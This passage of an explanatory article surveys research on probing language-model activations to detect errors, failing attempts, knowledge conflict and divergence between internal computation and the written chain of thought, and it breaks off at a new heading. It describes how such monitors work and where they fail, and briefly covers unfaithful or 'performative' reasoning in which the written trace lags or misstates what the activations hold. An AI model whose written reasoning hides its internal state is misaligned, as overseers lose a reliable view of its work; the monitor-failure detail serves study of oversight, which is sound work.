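# Tracking internal signals of conflict across a model's chain of thought

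## What does it mean to track conflict inside a chain of thought?

Many language models write out their reasoning, or chain of thought, before they answer. Developers train reasoning models to write long chains of thought. As a model writes, it computes large vectors of numbers called activations, and only some of the information in them appears in the text. In 2025 and 2026, many researchers trained small classifiers, called probes, to predict from the activations things that a reader of the text might miss, such as whether a step is wrong, whether the attempt will probably fail, or whether the picture and the prompt conflict. Tracking conflict means using probes this way throughout the chain.

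Reading internal signals before the model finishes its answer could let a monitor stop or redo a failing attempt early, which a check on the final answer can't do. It could also expose an override, where the activations carry the right answer or a warning but the later output goes against it. Most of the evidence comes from open-weight models, whose activations anyone can inspect, and from mathematics and multiple-choice questions, which are easy to grade.

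### One slip and three places to look

Take an invented problem. A library lends 248 books on Monday, 375 on Tuesday and 160 on Wednesday. How many is that in all? A model writes:

> Step 1. Monday and Tuesday: 248 + 375 = 523.
>
> Step 2. Add Wednesday: 523 + 160 = 683.
>
> Answer: 683.

The model dropped a carry in step 1, where the correct sum is 623, and then did correct arithmetic on the wrong result. A trace is the whole chain of thought from one attempt, and a prefix is the problem plus the trace up to some step.

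Anyone who redoes the first sum in the text can find the slip. Another place to look for conflict is the output probabilities. A model writes one token at a time (a word, a piece of a word, or in some models a single digit), and before each token it computes a probability for every token that could come next. After the first equals sign, these might be 0.55 for "5" and 0.40 for "6". Once the model has picked "5", the text doesn't show how close the two probabilities were.

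The activations lie further back. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which consist of a stack of layers. At each token position a layer takes in a vector, adds the results of its own computation and passes the sum on. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, write this as

h(layer) = h(layer − 1) + attention + MLP

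where attention brings in information from other token positions and the MLP, a small network, transforms each position separately. One of the models in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, by Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), has 32 layers and 2,560 numbers per vector, so every token leaves behind some 80,000 numbers. The output probabilities come from the last layer alone. According to *What do your logits know?* (2026), earlier probing work had already established that the vectors hold information beyond the next-token predictions.

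At the equals sign, that information can include the correct sum. Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, gave a small model, Gemma 2 2B, three-digit addition problems and recorded its activations at the "=". One set of probes predicted the first digit the model was about to write, and another predicted the first digit of the correct sum. In the late layers, the better probes in both sets were right more than 90% of the time on data balanced between correct and incorrect outputs. In the library example, probes at the first equals sign might well return 5 for the digit the model is about to write and 6 for the correct one.

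### Four things that go by the name of conflict

The term "internal conflict" covers four different things that the studies measure. Each needs its own kind of label, meaning the right answer that a probe learns to predict.

An error signal is information that a particular step or intermediate answer is wrong. In arithmetic, a program can label each step right or wrong. *The Validation Gap* (2025) used prompts that contained deliberate errors and tested whether the activations still encoded the correct result. In free-form reasoning, a person or another model has to grade the steps. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) used Gemini 2.0 Flash to extract each intermediate answer and compare it with the true one. They labeled only proposed answers to the whole problem. The "523" in step 1 isn't one, so they would merge that step with the nearest stretch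 of text that has a label.

Uncertainty concerns the attempt as a whole: how likely is it, from here, to end in a right answer? The cheap label is the grade of the final answer, copied back to every prefix. The expensive label comes from rollouts, which are fresh continuations that the model generates from a given prefix. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, define the value of a prefix as the probability that a continuation from it ends correctly, and estimate it by the share of K rollouts that do. They used 8 rollouts for most prefixes and 16 for some. With invented counts, the library trace might look like this:

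| Prefix ends after | Is the latest step valid? | Rollouts that reach 783, out of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| the problem | (no step yet) | 7 |
| step 1 | no | 1 |
| step 2 | yes | 0 |

Step 2 is valid but the attempt is still lost, so a perfect error probe and a perfect uncertainty probe would disagree there. The final grade also groups together failures with different causes. Subhnil and colleagues point out that a wrong answer can mean that the problem is too hard for the model, that another attempt would have worked, or that one step ruined a good attempt.

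Conflict can also come from contradictory sources, even if nobody has made a mistake. For example, a photograph of the library's ledger might show 375 for Tuesday while the prompt gives 357. *Diagnosing Knowledge Conflict in Multimodal Long-Chain Reasoning* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) considers three sources: the image, the text, and what the model remembers from training. It distinguishes objective conflict, which exists in the input whatever the model does, from effective conflict, which is active at a given token. The researchers assigned the objective label based on how they built each example. For the effective label, they had a language model mark the stretches of the trace where the conflict plays a part, and every token inherits the label of its stretch. In the three models they tested, 78 to 90% of traces contained at least one such stretch, but these stretches covered only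 4 to 8% of tokens. Because the effective labels come from the written trace, a probe that reproduces them may not have found anything beyond what is already in the text.

Detecting a mismatch between activations and text requires two readings of the same prefix, one from each. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict which of four options the model would eventually choose, right or wrong, so they only had to let the model finish to get the label. They compared the probes with a text monitor, a second model that reads only the written reasoning and names the option it points to, or returns "N/A" if there is none yet. They also used forced answering, which cuts the trace short and makes the model choose immediately. They call the reasoning performative when the probes and forced answers are accurate well before the monitor is. *Towards a Mechanistic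 Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*, a survey by Hu, Gu and colleagues (2026), describes unfaithful reasoning in much the same way, as a divergence between internal computation and the written chain. Uncertainty alone is not a mismatch, since a model that writes "I'm not sure of this sum" may be reporting its uncertainty accurately.

### Building a probe

The simplest method is close to that of *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Yuan, Su and colleagues, 2026), which uses a probe to predict whether a trace will end in a wrong answer.

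1. Generate traces, grade them, and cut them into steps. There is no standard cut. Boppana and colleagues split at blank lines. Zhang and colleagues do too, but then join paragraphs until a word like "wait" or "alternatively" signals a new line of attack. Subhnil and colleagues merge blocks until each has at least 400 tokens. A "step" in one study can be many times longer than in another.

2. Take one vector per step, usually the activation at its last token, and standardise it so that each of its numbers has mean zero and unit variance over the training data.

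3. Fit p = sigmoid(w·h + b). Here h is the vector, w holds one weight per number, b is a constant, and the sigmoid squeezes any value into the range from 0 to 1. With just two numbers, h = (1.2, 0.4), w = (1.5, −1) and b = −0.2, the sum is 1.8 − 0.4 − 0.2 = 1.2 and p is 0.77. Training picks the w and b that give high p to wrong traces and low p to correct ones, with a penalty on large weights. The penalty matters, because Yuan and colleagues trained on only 100 problems and the vectors have thousands of entries.

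4. Split the data by problem, so that no problem appears in both training and test sets. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) gives the reason: the states from a single chain are strongly correlated. If they fall on both sides of the split, the probe can score well by recognising the chain.

5. Choose a layer. *Model Internals Speak Volumes* (2026) describes the two habits in the field, a rule of thumb that favours the middle layers and a sweep over all of them. Yuan and colleagues swept, and kept the layer with the best cross-validated score on the training problems. Choosing on the test problems would inflate the result.

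6. Apply the probe to every prefix of a new trace. The output is a curve, perhaps 0.2 after the problem, 0.7 after step 1 and 0.75 after step 2.

That curve is easy to over-read. When every step is labeled with the final grade, the best possible probe outputs the average success rate of all prefixes whose activations it can't distinguish. Subhnil and colleagues prove that this average equals the value of the individual prefix only if the activations the probe receives retain all the information in the prefix that is relevant to the outcome.

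Some studies replace the weighted sum with a small neural network, which can pick up patterns that a linear probe misses but may learn to do the task itself. Sun and colleagues checked for this and found that the two numbers to be added were almost perfectly readable at layer 5, but probes could not predict their sum well until much deeper layers. If the probes had been doing the addition themselves, they should have been able to predict the sum at layer 5.

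### Which token, and how many

A probe's result can depend on which token the vector comes from. Han and colleagues gave Qwen3.5-4B puzzles with several candidate answers and trained probes to predict the final one, with chance at about 0.18. Accuracy was 0.182 sixteen tokens before the model first wrote the answer in its conclusion, 0.393 four tokens before, 0.857 one token before, and 0.389 two tokens after the mention. At the token just before the model named a wrong candidate it was only considering, a probe for the upcoming name reached 0.966, while a probe for the final answer reached 0.221, close to chance. A high score just before a name appears may therefore reflect only the upcoming word, and is poor evidence that the model has settled on an answer.

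This doesn't hold everywhere. Han and colleagues found the final answer easier to decode than the next mention when they tested Qwen3-8B on general-knowledge questions, using a probe that took in the whole prefix. The model, task, token positions and probe all changed at once, and they don't claim to know which of these changes made the difference.

Combining information from the whole prefix is called pooling. An attention probe learns a weight for every token, then classifies the weighted average of the vectors. Boppana and colleagues found that attention probes worked on two large reasoning models, while ordinary linear probes on single tokens stayed near chance at all layers and positions. They explain that answer information sits at particular tokens, so a probe on an arbitrary token is likely to miss it. One can also pool the scores instead of the vectors. On 89 traces, Yuan and colleagues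 got 0.80 from either the last token or the highest step score, and 0.83 from the average over steps, but that gap is too small to mean much in a sample of that size.

Those figures are AUROCs, the commonest score in this literature.

### AUROC and calibration

AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores above a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting as half. Suppose a probe for wrong answers gives three wrong traces scores of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and three correct traces 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. The wrong traces at 0.8 and 0.6 score above all three correct ones. The wrong trace at 0.3 scores above the correct traces at 0.2 and 0.1 but below the one at 0.5. The wrong trace therefore scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.89. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

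The measure doesn't require a cutoff, and it doesn't reward a probe for always predicting the more common outcome. But it also doesn't show how the probe performs at a particular cutoff. In this example, flagging every trace that scores 0.5 or above catches two of the three wrong traces and raises one false alarm.

Calibration is how closely predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. If the scores are well calibrated, about 70% of the traces that score around 0.7 will turn out wrong. Halving all six scores above changes the calibration but leaves the AUROC at 0.89, because the order is the same. A common summary of calibration is the expected calibration error, which groups predictions into bins and averages the gap between the mean prediction and the actual frequency in each bin, giving fuller bins more weight.

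Two probes can have similar AUROCs but very different calibration errors. For one 8-billion-parameter model, Zhang and colleagues trained a probe on MATH, a set of competition problems, and tested it on the harder AIME problems. Its AUROC there was 0.76, modestly below the 0.80 of a probe trained on AIME itself, but its calibration error was 0.28, compared with 0.10. A rule such as "stop when the probe's confidence reaches 90%" would be risky after such a move.

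A probe can also be well calibrated on average but perform badly on a subgroup. Subhnil and colleagues' main probe was well calibrated overall, yet at a cutoff of 0.5 on their 8B model it missed 81% of the failures in which one step had ruined a recoverable attempt. Wrong traces were a minority of the data, so they had little effect on the average.

### What else could the probe have picked up?

Difficulty is the most serious rival explanation. Hard problems produce more wrong answers, so a probe that detects only the difficulty of the problem will score well without any information about how this attempt is going. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, splits the usual score into two parts:

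pooled AUROC = λ × (AUROC within problems) + (1 − λ) × (AUROC between problems)

where λ is the share of wrong-correct pairs that come from the same problem. Many studies use one attempt per problem. Then λ is zero, and the score contains no comparison between attempts at the same problem. To see how far difficulty alone could go, Bulut scored each of 192,315 public DeepSeek-R1 traces by how often the other attempts at its problem had succeeded. That gave an AUROC of 0.873 without looking at the trace at all. Bulut also rebuilt a published probe that uses only the first four tokens of reasoning. It reached 0.849 across problems and 0.496 within them, which is chance.

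Yuan and colleagues compared attempts at the same problem and still found a difference between wrong and correct traces. In Qwen2.5-3B, wrong traces had an average error score of 0.481 and correct ones 0.278. In Qwen2.5-14B the gap was much smaller, with averages of 0.502 and 0.454. Each figure is based on 18 problems. The two papers are compatible, since Bulut tested the first 512 tokens and Yuan and colleagues tested finished traces. But if a study doesn't compare attempts at the same problem, a high AUROC could mostly reflect problem difficulty.

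Length and format can be confounds too. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), the depth of the required proof and the length of the prompt predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.686, compared with 0.758 for the activations. *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode in Language Model* (2026) reports a worse case, in which probes meant to identify the type of reasoning were 100% accurate but fell to chance once the effects of data source, number of answer options and response length were removed from the activations. Features of the written text can also predict nearly as well as a probe. Subhnil and colleagues built a classifier from eleven such features, including sentence length and how often the model backtracks, and it reached 0.77 to 0.78, compared with 0.81 for their probe.

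### Decodable and used

If a probe passes all these controls, the information can be decoded from the activations, but the model may not use it. In the library example, "623" could be decodable at the equals sign and still have no influence on what the model writes next. *Probing Classifiers* (2021), a review of the method, warned that it is "less obvious" what one can infer from a probe's success. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) adds that when a probe fails, the information may be absent, or it may be present in a form that a weighted sum can't extract.

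To test for use, researchers change the activations and watch the output. Steering adds or removes a direction while the model writes. Yuan and colleagues take the probe's weight vector, scale it to length one (call it u) and compute

h′ = h − α(h·u)u

With α = 1 this deletes whatever part of the activation lies along the probe's direction, and with α = 2 it reverses that part. Activation patching copies activations from one run into another. In the blended version of Yuan and colleagues,

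h′ = (1 − α)h(wrong run) + α·h(correct run)

so that α = 1 is a full replacement. If the error information drives the mistake, either operation ought to change the answer.

Neither test is conclusive. Almost any large push on the activations changes the output, so a steering result needs a comparison with random directions. *Linear Probes Detect Task Format* made that comparison with 20 random directions and found no clear difference (p = 0.286). Barez and colleagues caution that even when steering works, the direction may be only one of several places where the model represents the same thing. A failed patch is hard to interpret because the foreign vector may not fit the computation around it.

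A successful patch is more informative. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* reports an experiment that moved single activations from a chain of thought into a run where the same model had to answer directly. On average, 17% of these activations recovered the answer in LLaMA 3.1 8B, and 28% in Qwen 2.5 7B. Those activations can evidently produce the right answer in another run, but the original chain may not have depended on them.

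## Do activations show that a step or an intermediate answer is wrong?

Activations are a fairly good indicator of mistakes in mathematics. Small probes score correct steps and answers well above wrong ones, as long as the new problems resemble those in the training data. They do worse on other subjects, and attempts to find the first wrong step in a solution have had mixed results. It's also unclear whether the probes detect that an answer is correct or only that the model would keep it.

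These experiments define "wrong" in more than one way. Step 2 of the library example would count as right if each calculation were checked on its own, but wrong if the step were compared with the true answer. Some studies also count every step after the first error as wrong, whatever it contains.

### Single sums

Arithmetic is the simplest case to study because a program can grade every calculation. Sun and colleagues built an error detector from their two probes, one for the digit the model outputs and one for the correct digit. It flags a sum whenever the probes give different digits. The researchers also trained a single network to predict directly whether the model's answer was right. Most of their five designs were more than 90% accurate, and some came close to 95%, on data where guessing would be 50% accurate.

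The shape of the activations mattered. In the late layers, the activations for different digits lie roughly on a circle. A probe that outputs a single number along a line did poorly at every layer. A probe that projects the activation onto a plane and computes

digit = 10 × angle / 2π

did about as well as a network with 512 hidden units. All these probes predict only the first digit of the sum, but that covers nearly every mistake. Gemma 2 2B got 3,329 of 319,972 sums wrong, and all but one of those had a wrong first digit.

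Sun and colleagues think it more plausible that the activations carry partial, noisy information about the right answer, which the probe refines. They don't claim that the model holds a clean copy of the answer.

The researchers tested the detectors inside a chain of thought on word problems that need only addition, taken from GSM8K, a set of grade-school math exercises. They put in random three-digit numbers and told the model to write each calculation as an equation. Detectors trained on bare sums were about 85% accurate on these equations without further training, nearly as accurate as detectors trained on the word problems. When the model could write its steps freely, the best detector was 72% accurate. The weak point there was reading the true sum, since the best probe for the correct digit was right 69% of the time, compared with 87% for the best probe for the model's own digit.

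These test sets held about as many wrong steps as right ones, which makes a detector look more useful than it would be where errors are rare. In the word problems, 94% of the model's well-formatted equations were correct. Out of 1,000 such equations, a detector that is 85% accurate on both right and wrong ones would catch 50 of the 59 wrong equations but also flag 141 correct ones.

False alarms did little harm in the one use that Sun and colleagues tried. When the detector flagged an equation, they added a message such as "That step looks suspicious. Let's re-do just this step:" and had the model calculate again. Among 685 equations, the detector flagged 178 wrong and 22 correct ones. The best messages fixed only 21 of the 178 wrong equations (11.8%) and spoiled none of the correct ones. A firmer message ("That's definitely wrong") fixed 16 and spoiled one.

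### Intermediate answers in long traces

A reasoning model often proposes an answer, writes "wait", and tries another way, so one trace can contain several answers to the same problem. Zhang and colleagues tested whether the model's activations show which of these answers are right. They used six open-weight reasoning models, five of them trained on text from DeepSeek-R1, and problems from GSM8K, MATH, AIME and KnowLogic, a set of multiple-choice logic puzzles. They trained probes to predict whether each graded answer was right from the last-layer activation at the end of the piece of the trace that contained it. The probes could have a small hidden layer, but 15 of the 24 they selected had none, so a weighted sum of the activation values was enough for those.

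They report AUROCs above 0.7 for every model and dataset, although their transfer results include 0.67 for an 8B Llama model on the logic puzzles. Probes generally did better on larger models. The probe on the 32B Qwen model scored above 0.9 on AIME, but that test had only 104 answers from 25 problems.

The probes were also well calibrated, with an expected calibration error of 0.10 or lower in 21 of the 24 cases. The exceptions were the 1.5B Qwen model on AIME (0.14), the 32B Qwen model on AIME (0.13), and QwQ-32B on MATH (0.13). The probe for the 32B Qwen model ranked AIME answers very well, even though its probabilities were among the least accurate.

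Activations carry a signal about whether an intermediate answer is right before the model states that answer. Zhang and colleagues trained a probe on the 8B Llama model's activations at the end of every paragraph on MATH, using the grade of the next intermediate answer as the label. Accuracy peaked at 79% at the end of a piece of reasoning. It was 14 points lower a tenth of the way through, 10 points lower halfway through, and 5 points lower just before the end. Most of the gain came in the first and last tenths. Accuracy is a weak measure here, though, because about 77% of this model's intermediate answers in the training data were right.

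Zhang and colleagues also compared this model with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has the same base but no training in long reasoning. The probe for the Instruct model was much worse at predicting whether the final answer was right, and less well calibrated. The researchers suggest that training on long chains strengthens the signal. Such training can't be the only source, because Sun and colleagues found their arithmetic signal in Gemma 2 2B, which isn't a reasoning model either.

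Finally, they used the probe to stop early, cutting each MATH trace at the first intermediate answer whose score passed a threshold.

| Rule | Accuracy | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|
| Never stop early | 88.6% | 0 |
| Stop at 0.90 | 88.6% | 19% |
| Stop at 0.85 | 88.2% | 24% |

The 0.4-point loss in the last row is about two problems on a test set of roughly 500. Stopping every trace after the same number of answers scored about 82.5% at similar token use, compared with 87.4% for the probe at a threshold of 0.8. Zhang and colleagues conclude that reasoning models encode whether an answer is correct but don't use that information efficiently. The results at least show that much of the text after a high-scoring answer didn't improve accuracy.

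### The answer or the problem?

Problem difficulty, the rival explanation from the previous section, could explain some of these results. The MATH test for the 8B Llama model contained about seven intermediate answers per problem, so nearly all the right-wrong pairs used to calculate its AUROC are answers to different problems. Difficulty could also explain some of the token saving, because a probe that detected only difficulty would stop early on easy problems, where the first answer is usually right. Beating the fixed stopping rule doesn't rule out this explanation, because that rule treats all problems alike.

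*Rethinking Reasoning Paths as Phase-Structured Trajectories* (2026) compared right and wrong traces of the same question. AUROC was much lower than in the comparison across questions, for the models and benchmarks tested. In the comparison across questions, AUROC fell at first and rose again later in the trace, while the accuracy of forced answers increased as the trace went on. That would make sense if the early AUROC came mostly from differences between questions and the late AUROC mostly from differences between attempts.

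As another check, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, used a model's activations on the question alone to predict whether it would answer correctly, then repeated the prediction with another model's activations. They focused on questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. The model's own activations had a modest but consistent advantage on factual questions, but none in mathematics. So before the reasoning starts, a probe on mathematics seems to detect something about the question that any competent model's activations represent.

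The signal at an intermediate answer may still reflect more than the problem's difficulty. Bulut's early-window probe fell to chance among attempts at the same problem, but Bulut leaves open whether the result would differ at intermediate answers. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* found that activations early in the reasoning added little across questions once the baseline included difficulty, but could still separate two answers to the same question. The activations therefore probably carry some information about the attempt itself, but it is unknown how much of Zhang and colleagues' 0.84 on MATH comes from that information.

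### From one subject to another

If there were a single internal signal for "this is wrong", a probe trained on one subject should work on the next. Zhang and colleagues tested this by moving their probes between datasets. These are the AUROCs for the 8B Llama model:

| Trained on | GSM8K | MATH | AIME | Logic puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| MATH | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
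| Logic puzzles | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.67 |

Probes transfer well between GSM8K and MATH. The GSM8K probe performs close to chance on logic puzzles, but even the probe trained on puzzles reaches only 0.67 on them, and it ranks mathematics answers better than puzzle answers. Part of the problem must be that this model's signal on puzzles is weak. However, the puzzle probe's probabilities are poorly calibrated on mathematics, with calibration errors of 0.17 to 0.31.

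Transfer was better in the 32B Qwen model, where no probe scored below 0.72 on a new dataset. Size alone doesn't explain the better transfer, because the MATH probe scored 0.55 on GSM8K in QwQ-32B, which is just as large.

Results on short answers and single statements are similarly uneven, and researchers have drawn opposite conclusions from them. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) argues that there are several signals. Probes for different tasks mostly pointed in nearly unrelated directions, and they transferred only between tasks whose directions were aligned, such as trivia datasets. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), a probe trained on TruthfulQA, a set of common misconceptions, scored between 0.18 and 0.47 on a dataset of invented facts. A probe trained on the invented facts scored 0.99, so the information was present but lay along another direction.

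Transfer between two tasks can also work in only one direction. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026), a probe trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another scored 0.934 on trivia questions, but a probe trained on trivia questions scored only 0.587 on the sentence task. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), one probe trained on arithmetic scored 0.96 on factual recall, while a second probe trained on arithmetic did poorly.

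Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, think that such failures don't rule out a general direction, because a probe trained on one subject may learn a mixture of general features and features specific to that subject. They trained one probe on all their datasets together, and it did about as well on each as the best specialised probe. They also found that the usual measure of whether two directions are aligned is misleading, because it counts thousands of dimensions along which the activations hardly vary. When they weighted each dimension by how much the data vary along it, alignment explained 98% of the variation in transfer scores, up from 56%.

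That argument seems right, since general and local directions can coexist and a mixed training set is the obvious way to look for the general one. But Ying and colleagues trained their joint probe on examples from every domain they tested it on, so their result doesn't show that a probe will work on a subject missing from its training data.

### Correct, or only endorsed?

A direction that does transfer might represent whether the model endorses an answer, rather than whether the answer is correct. A probe trained on correctness could learn endorsement because a model usually endorses its right answers and rejects its wrong ones. But a model that writes 14 × 14 = 197 may also answer "Yes" when asked whether that is correct.

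Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, separated the two. Lu had four instruction-tuned models answer mathematics problems and questions about film actors, then asked each model whether its answer was correct. This gave four groups with average activations A (right and endorsed), B (right but rejected), C (wrong but endorsed) and D (wrong and rejected). From these averages Lu computed two directions:

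endorsement = ½[(A − B) + (C − D)]

correctness = ½[(A − C) + (B − D)]

The tests used only groups B and C, where the correctness and endorsement labels are exact opposites. Lu fitted the directions on one subject and applied them to the other. The endorsement direction predicted endorsement in all eight tests, with AUROCs from 0.57 to 0.93. The correctness direction had AUROCs from 0.17 to 0.44, so it tended to rank wrong but endorsed answers above right but rejected ones. A simpler direction, the average of all right answers minus the average of all wrong ones, also tended to rank them in the wrong order in all eight tests. The gap between the endorsement and correctness directions remained after controlling for answer length and the probability the model assigned to its answer.

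This is a serious problem for monitoring, since confident errors are the most important ones to catch. But the result is limited, because Lu kept only questions that a model sometimes got right and sometimes wrong, and only high-confidence judgements. The directions were differences of averages, taken at the end of short answers, and the models had at most 14 billion parameters. A probe trained directly on a reasoning model's intermediate answers might do better, but Zhang and colleagues didn't separate out the cases where the model was sure and wrong.

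Some evidence suggests that a probe can predict correctness better than the model's own verdict does. In *Auditing the Judge* (2026), a correctness probe had a higher AUROC than the model's yes/no judgement in all 15 combinations of three models and five difficulty levels on MATH. The margin was between 0.02 and 0.19 and persisted on the hardest problems. The probe therefore can't be merely copying the stated verdict, although it might be reading a less noisy version of the same self-assessment.

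### Finding the first wrong step

Grading an answer is easier than finding where the reasoning first went wrong. In *Where Does Reasoning Break?*, Alvarez and Baheri (2026) treat the activations of successive steps as points on a path. They expect the path to be smooth when the solution is correct and to jump at the first error.

Their measure works like this:

1. Average the activations over all tokens in a step, which gives one vector per step.
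2. Subtract the mean of the trace's correct steps and divide by their spread.
3. Project the result onto 16 directions along which first errors stand out while correct steps vary little. These are the leading eigenvectors of M = (μ₁ − μ₀)(μ₁ − μ₀)ᵀ + C₁ − C₀, where μ and C are the mean and covariance of first-error steps (1) and correct steps (0).
4. Describe the movement. With z(t) for the projected position of step t, the speed is the length of z(t) − z(t−1), and the acceleration is the length of z(t) − 2z(t−1) + z(t−2). Other features capture the distance from the correct steps and changes of direction.
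5. Feed the features to a small network, and report the first step whose score passes a threshold.

For example, if four steps were at positions 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 2.3 on a line, the speeds between them would be 0.1, 0.1 and 2.0, so the fourth step would stand out. In the real data, 84% of first errors fell outside the main cloud of correct steps, compared with 41% of the steps after an error. The path often drifts back towards normal after an error, so the method looks for the first jump.

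Step 2 requires knowing which reasoning steps are correct. Alvarez and Baheri call this version the teacher and say that nobody could deploy it. It also has a built-in advantage, because correct steps will tend to lie near a centre computed from them. The deployable version, the student, is a network that learns to imitate the teacher from raw activations. It processes the whole finished trace, so it can't flag errors during generation.

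The table gives the percentage of traces in which each method found the first error. ProcessBench and PRM800K contain math solutions with labeled steps, while HaluEval and TruthfulQA concern factual claims.

| Method | ProcessBench | PRM800K | HaluEval | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher (needs the labels) | 68.7 | 88.4 | 68.7 | 93.2 |
| Student | 34.4 | 92.9 | 78.6 | 96.8 |
| Linear probe | 24.4 | 68.8 | 68.7 | 89.3 |
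| Token entropy | 46.3 | 43.8 | 42.3 | 68.5 |

Token entropy measures how spread out the model's next-token probabilities are, and needs no probe. On ProcessBench, token entropy and two other simple baselines located the first error more often than the student did, but the student was well ahead on the other three datasets.

The student generalized poorly to other models and datasets. It separated right from wrong steps with an AUROC of about 0.94 on the model it was trained on, but scored between 0.33 and 0.59 on other models. That is unsurprising, since different models' activations don't share a coordinate system. The results on datasets held out of training are more worrying. The student scored between 0.51 and 0.63 on these, and even the teacher fell to 0.59 when ProcessBench was held out.

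Alvarez and Baheri kept prompts separate between training and test data and gave the baselines the same splits, but they didn't include a baseline that uses only a step's position. They label every step after the first error as wrong, so late steps are labeled wrong more often than early ones, and a method could gain a good deal from position alone. Length can also distort geometric measures. *Geometry of Divergence* (2026), which tracked activations over multi-turn tasks, observed that failed attempts ran longer and that longer paths look more curved whether or not they succeed.

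### An invalid step and a fatal step

A step is locally invalid if it is wrong when judged on its own. Process reward models, which are separate models that grade each step, learn to identify such steps from human labels. *ReProbe* (Ni, Fadeeva and colleagues, 2025) offers a substitute that needs less compute, a probe with fewer than ten million parameters. A step is fatal if the model will almost never reach the right answer after it.

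An invalid step can be the one that makes an attempt fail. Subhnil and colleagues give the example of a sign error in a sound approach, after which the model follows the wrong branch to the end. But an invalid step can also be harmless, as step 1 would have been if the model in the library example had written 523 and then "wait, 623". A valid step can also make an attempt fail, for example if the model chooses a legitimate method that is too long for it to finish.

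Sun and colleagues' detector targets local errors, as do methods that trace the circuits behind a step. Alvarez and Baheri look for the first such error. Subhnil and colleagues note that even a perfect detector of invalid steps wouldn't necessarily identify the one that leads to a wrong final answer, especially in long traces where the model revises its work. A monitor that restarted the model at every invalid step would discard attempts that the model was about to correct.

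## How early can a probe tell that a chain will fail?

Probes can predict failure better than chance from the first step of a chain, and even before the model has written anything. But most of that early signal seems to reflect the problem rather than the particular attempt. When researchers compare attempts at the same problem, early activations barely predict which ones will fail. The activations of right and wrong attempts differ more clearly towards the end of the chain.

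### The claim that the model knows at step 1

Yuan and colleagues make the strongest claim for early detection. They write that the model "knows" from step 1 whether its reasoning will succeed. Their evidence comes from nine open-weight models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters: six Qwen2.5 models, Llama-3.1-8B, Phi-3.5-mini, and a 7B reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. For each model, they trained a probe to detect wrong final answers from the activation at the last token of the finished trace, using 100 MATH problems solved in numbered steps.

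In cross-validation on those problems, where each trace gets its score from a probe trained on other traces, AUROC ranged from 0.67 for the 7B Qwen model to 0.98 for the 72B one. On 200 new problems, the probe for the 3B Qwen model reached 0.95, which is the paper's headline figure. Yuan and colleagues then used 89 traces from the 3B model to see how much of this was available earlier:

| Activation used | AUROC |
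|---|---|
| First step only | 0.787 |
| Last step only | 0.754 |
| Highest score over all steps | 0.800 |
| Average score over all steps | 0.827 |
| Last token of the full trace | 0.800 |

The paper concludes that the first step gives 98% of full-trace performance, because 0.787 is 98% of 0.800. This overstates how well the first step does. The headline score of 0.95 also comes from the last token of the full trace, so the same kind of probe scored 0.15 lower in the sample used for this comparison, and the paper doesn't explain why. Measured against 0.95, the first step gives less than two-thirds of the improvement over guessing. The first-step estimate is also imprecise, with a 95% interval from 0.634 to 0.840. Another table gives the same 0.787 with a sample size of 200.

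The first step isn't always early in a chain. It is half of the chain in the paper's example of a hidden error, where the question is how much milk a farmer collects in a week from 52 cows that each give 5 liters a day. The model correctly computes 260 liters in step 1, then multiplies by 30 instead of 7 in step 2 and answers 7,800. First-step AUROC was lower on the distilled reasoning model, at 0.686.

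### Is the warning missing from the text?

Yuan and colleagues also trained a classifier on the words of the first step, which reached only 0.590. They call the difference of 0.197 a concealment gap. Correct and wrong traces didn't differ significantly in length or in how many numbers they contained, and at most 1% contained hedging language.

But this classifier only weighs words by how often they occur and how rare they are, so it can't follow an argument or check a sum. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* tested stronger text classifiers on a logic task, using the first 48 tokens of answers that hadn't yet stated a conclusion. A word-weighting classifier scored 0.641 and the activation probe scored 0.758. DeBERTa, a fine-tuned language model given only the text, scored 0.770. A second fine-tuned text classifier scored only 0.552, so results vary a lot between text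 classifiers. The gap of 0.197 shows that a simple text classifier misses the warning, but a stronger one might catch it.

### Two time courses

Yuan and colleagues also compared the average error scores of wrong and correct traces at each step. In the 3B Qwen model, the gap was largest at step 1 (0.41). In the 7B model, it grew from 0.11 to 0.38 over the trace. They suggest that the 3B model commits early to a flawed path, while in the 7B model evidence of the error builds up.

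A probe that detects difficulty would produce the 3B pattern too, since a hard problem is already hard at step 1. Difficulty alone explains the 7B pattern less easily, but later steps also contain more visible mistakes. Only long traces have late steps, so the averages for those steps may come from a different mix of problems. The 7B probe was also the weakest of the nine in cross-validation. With two models and such different probes, it's hard to say whether the two patterns reflect different ways of failing.

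### Confident and wrong

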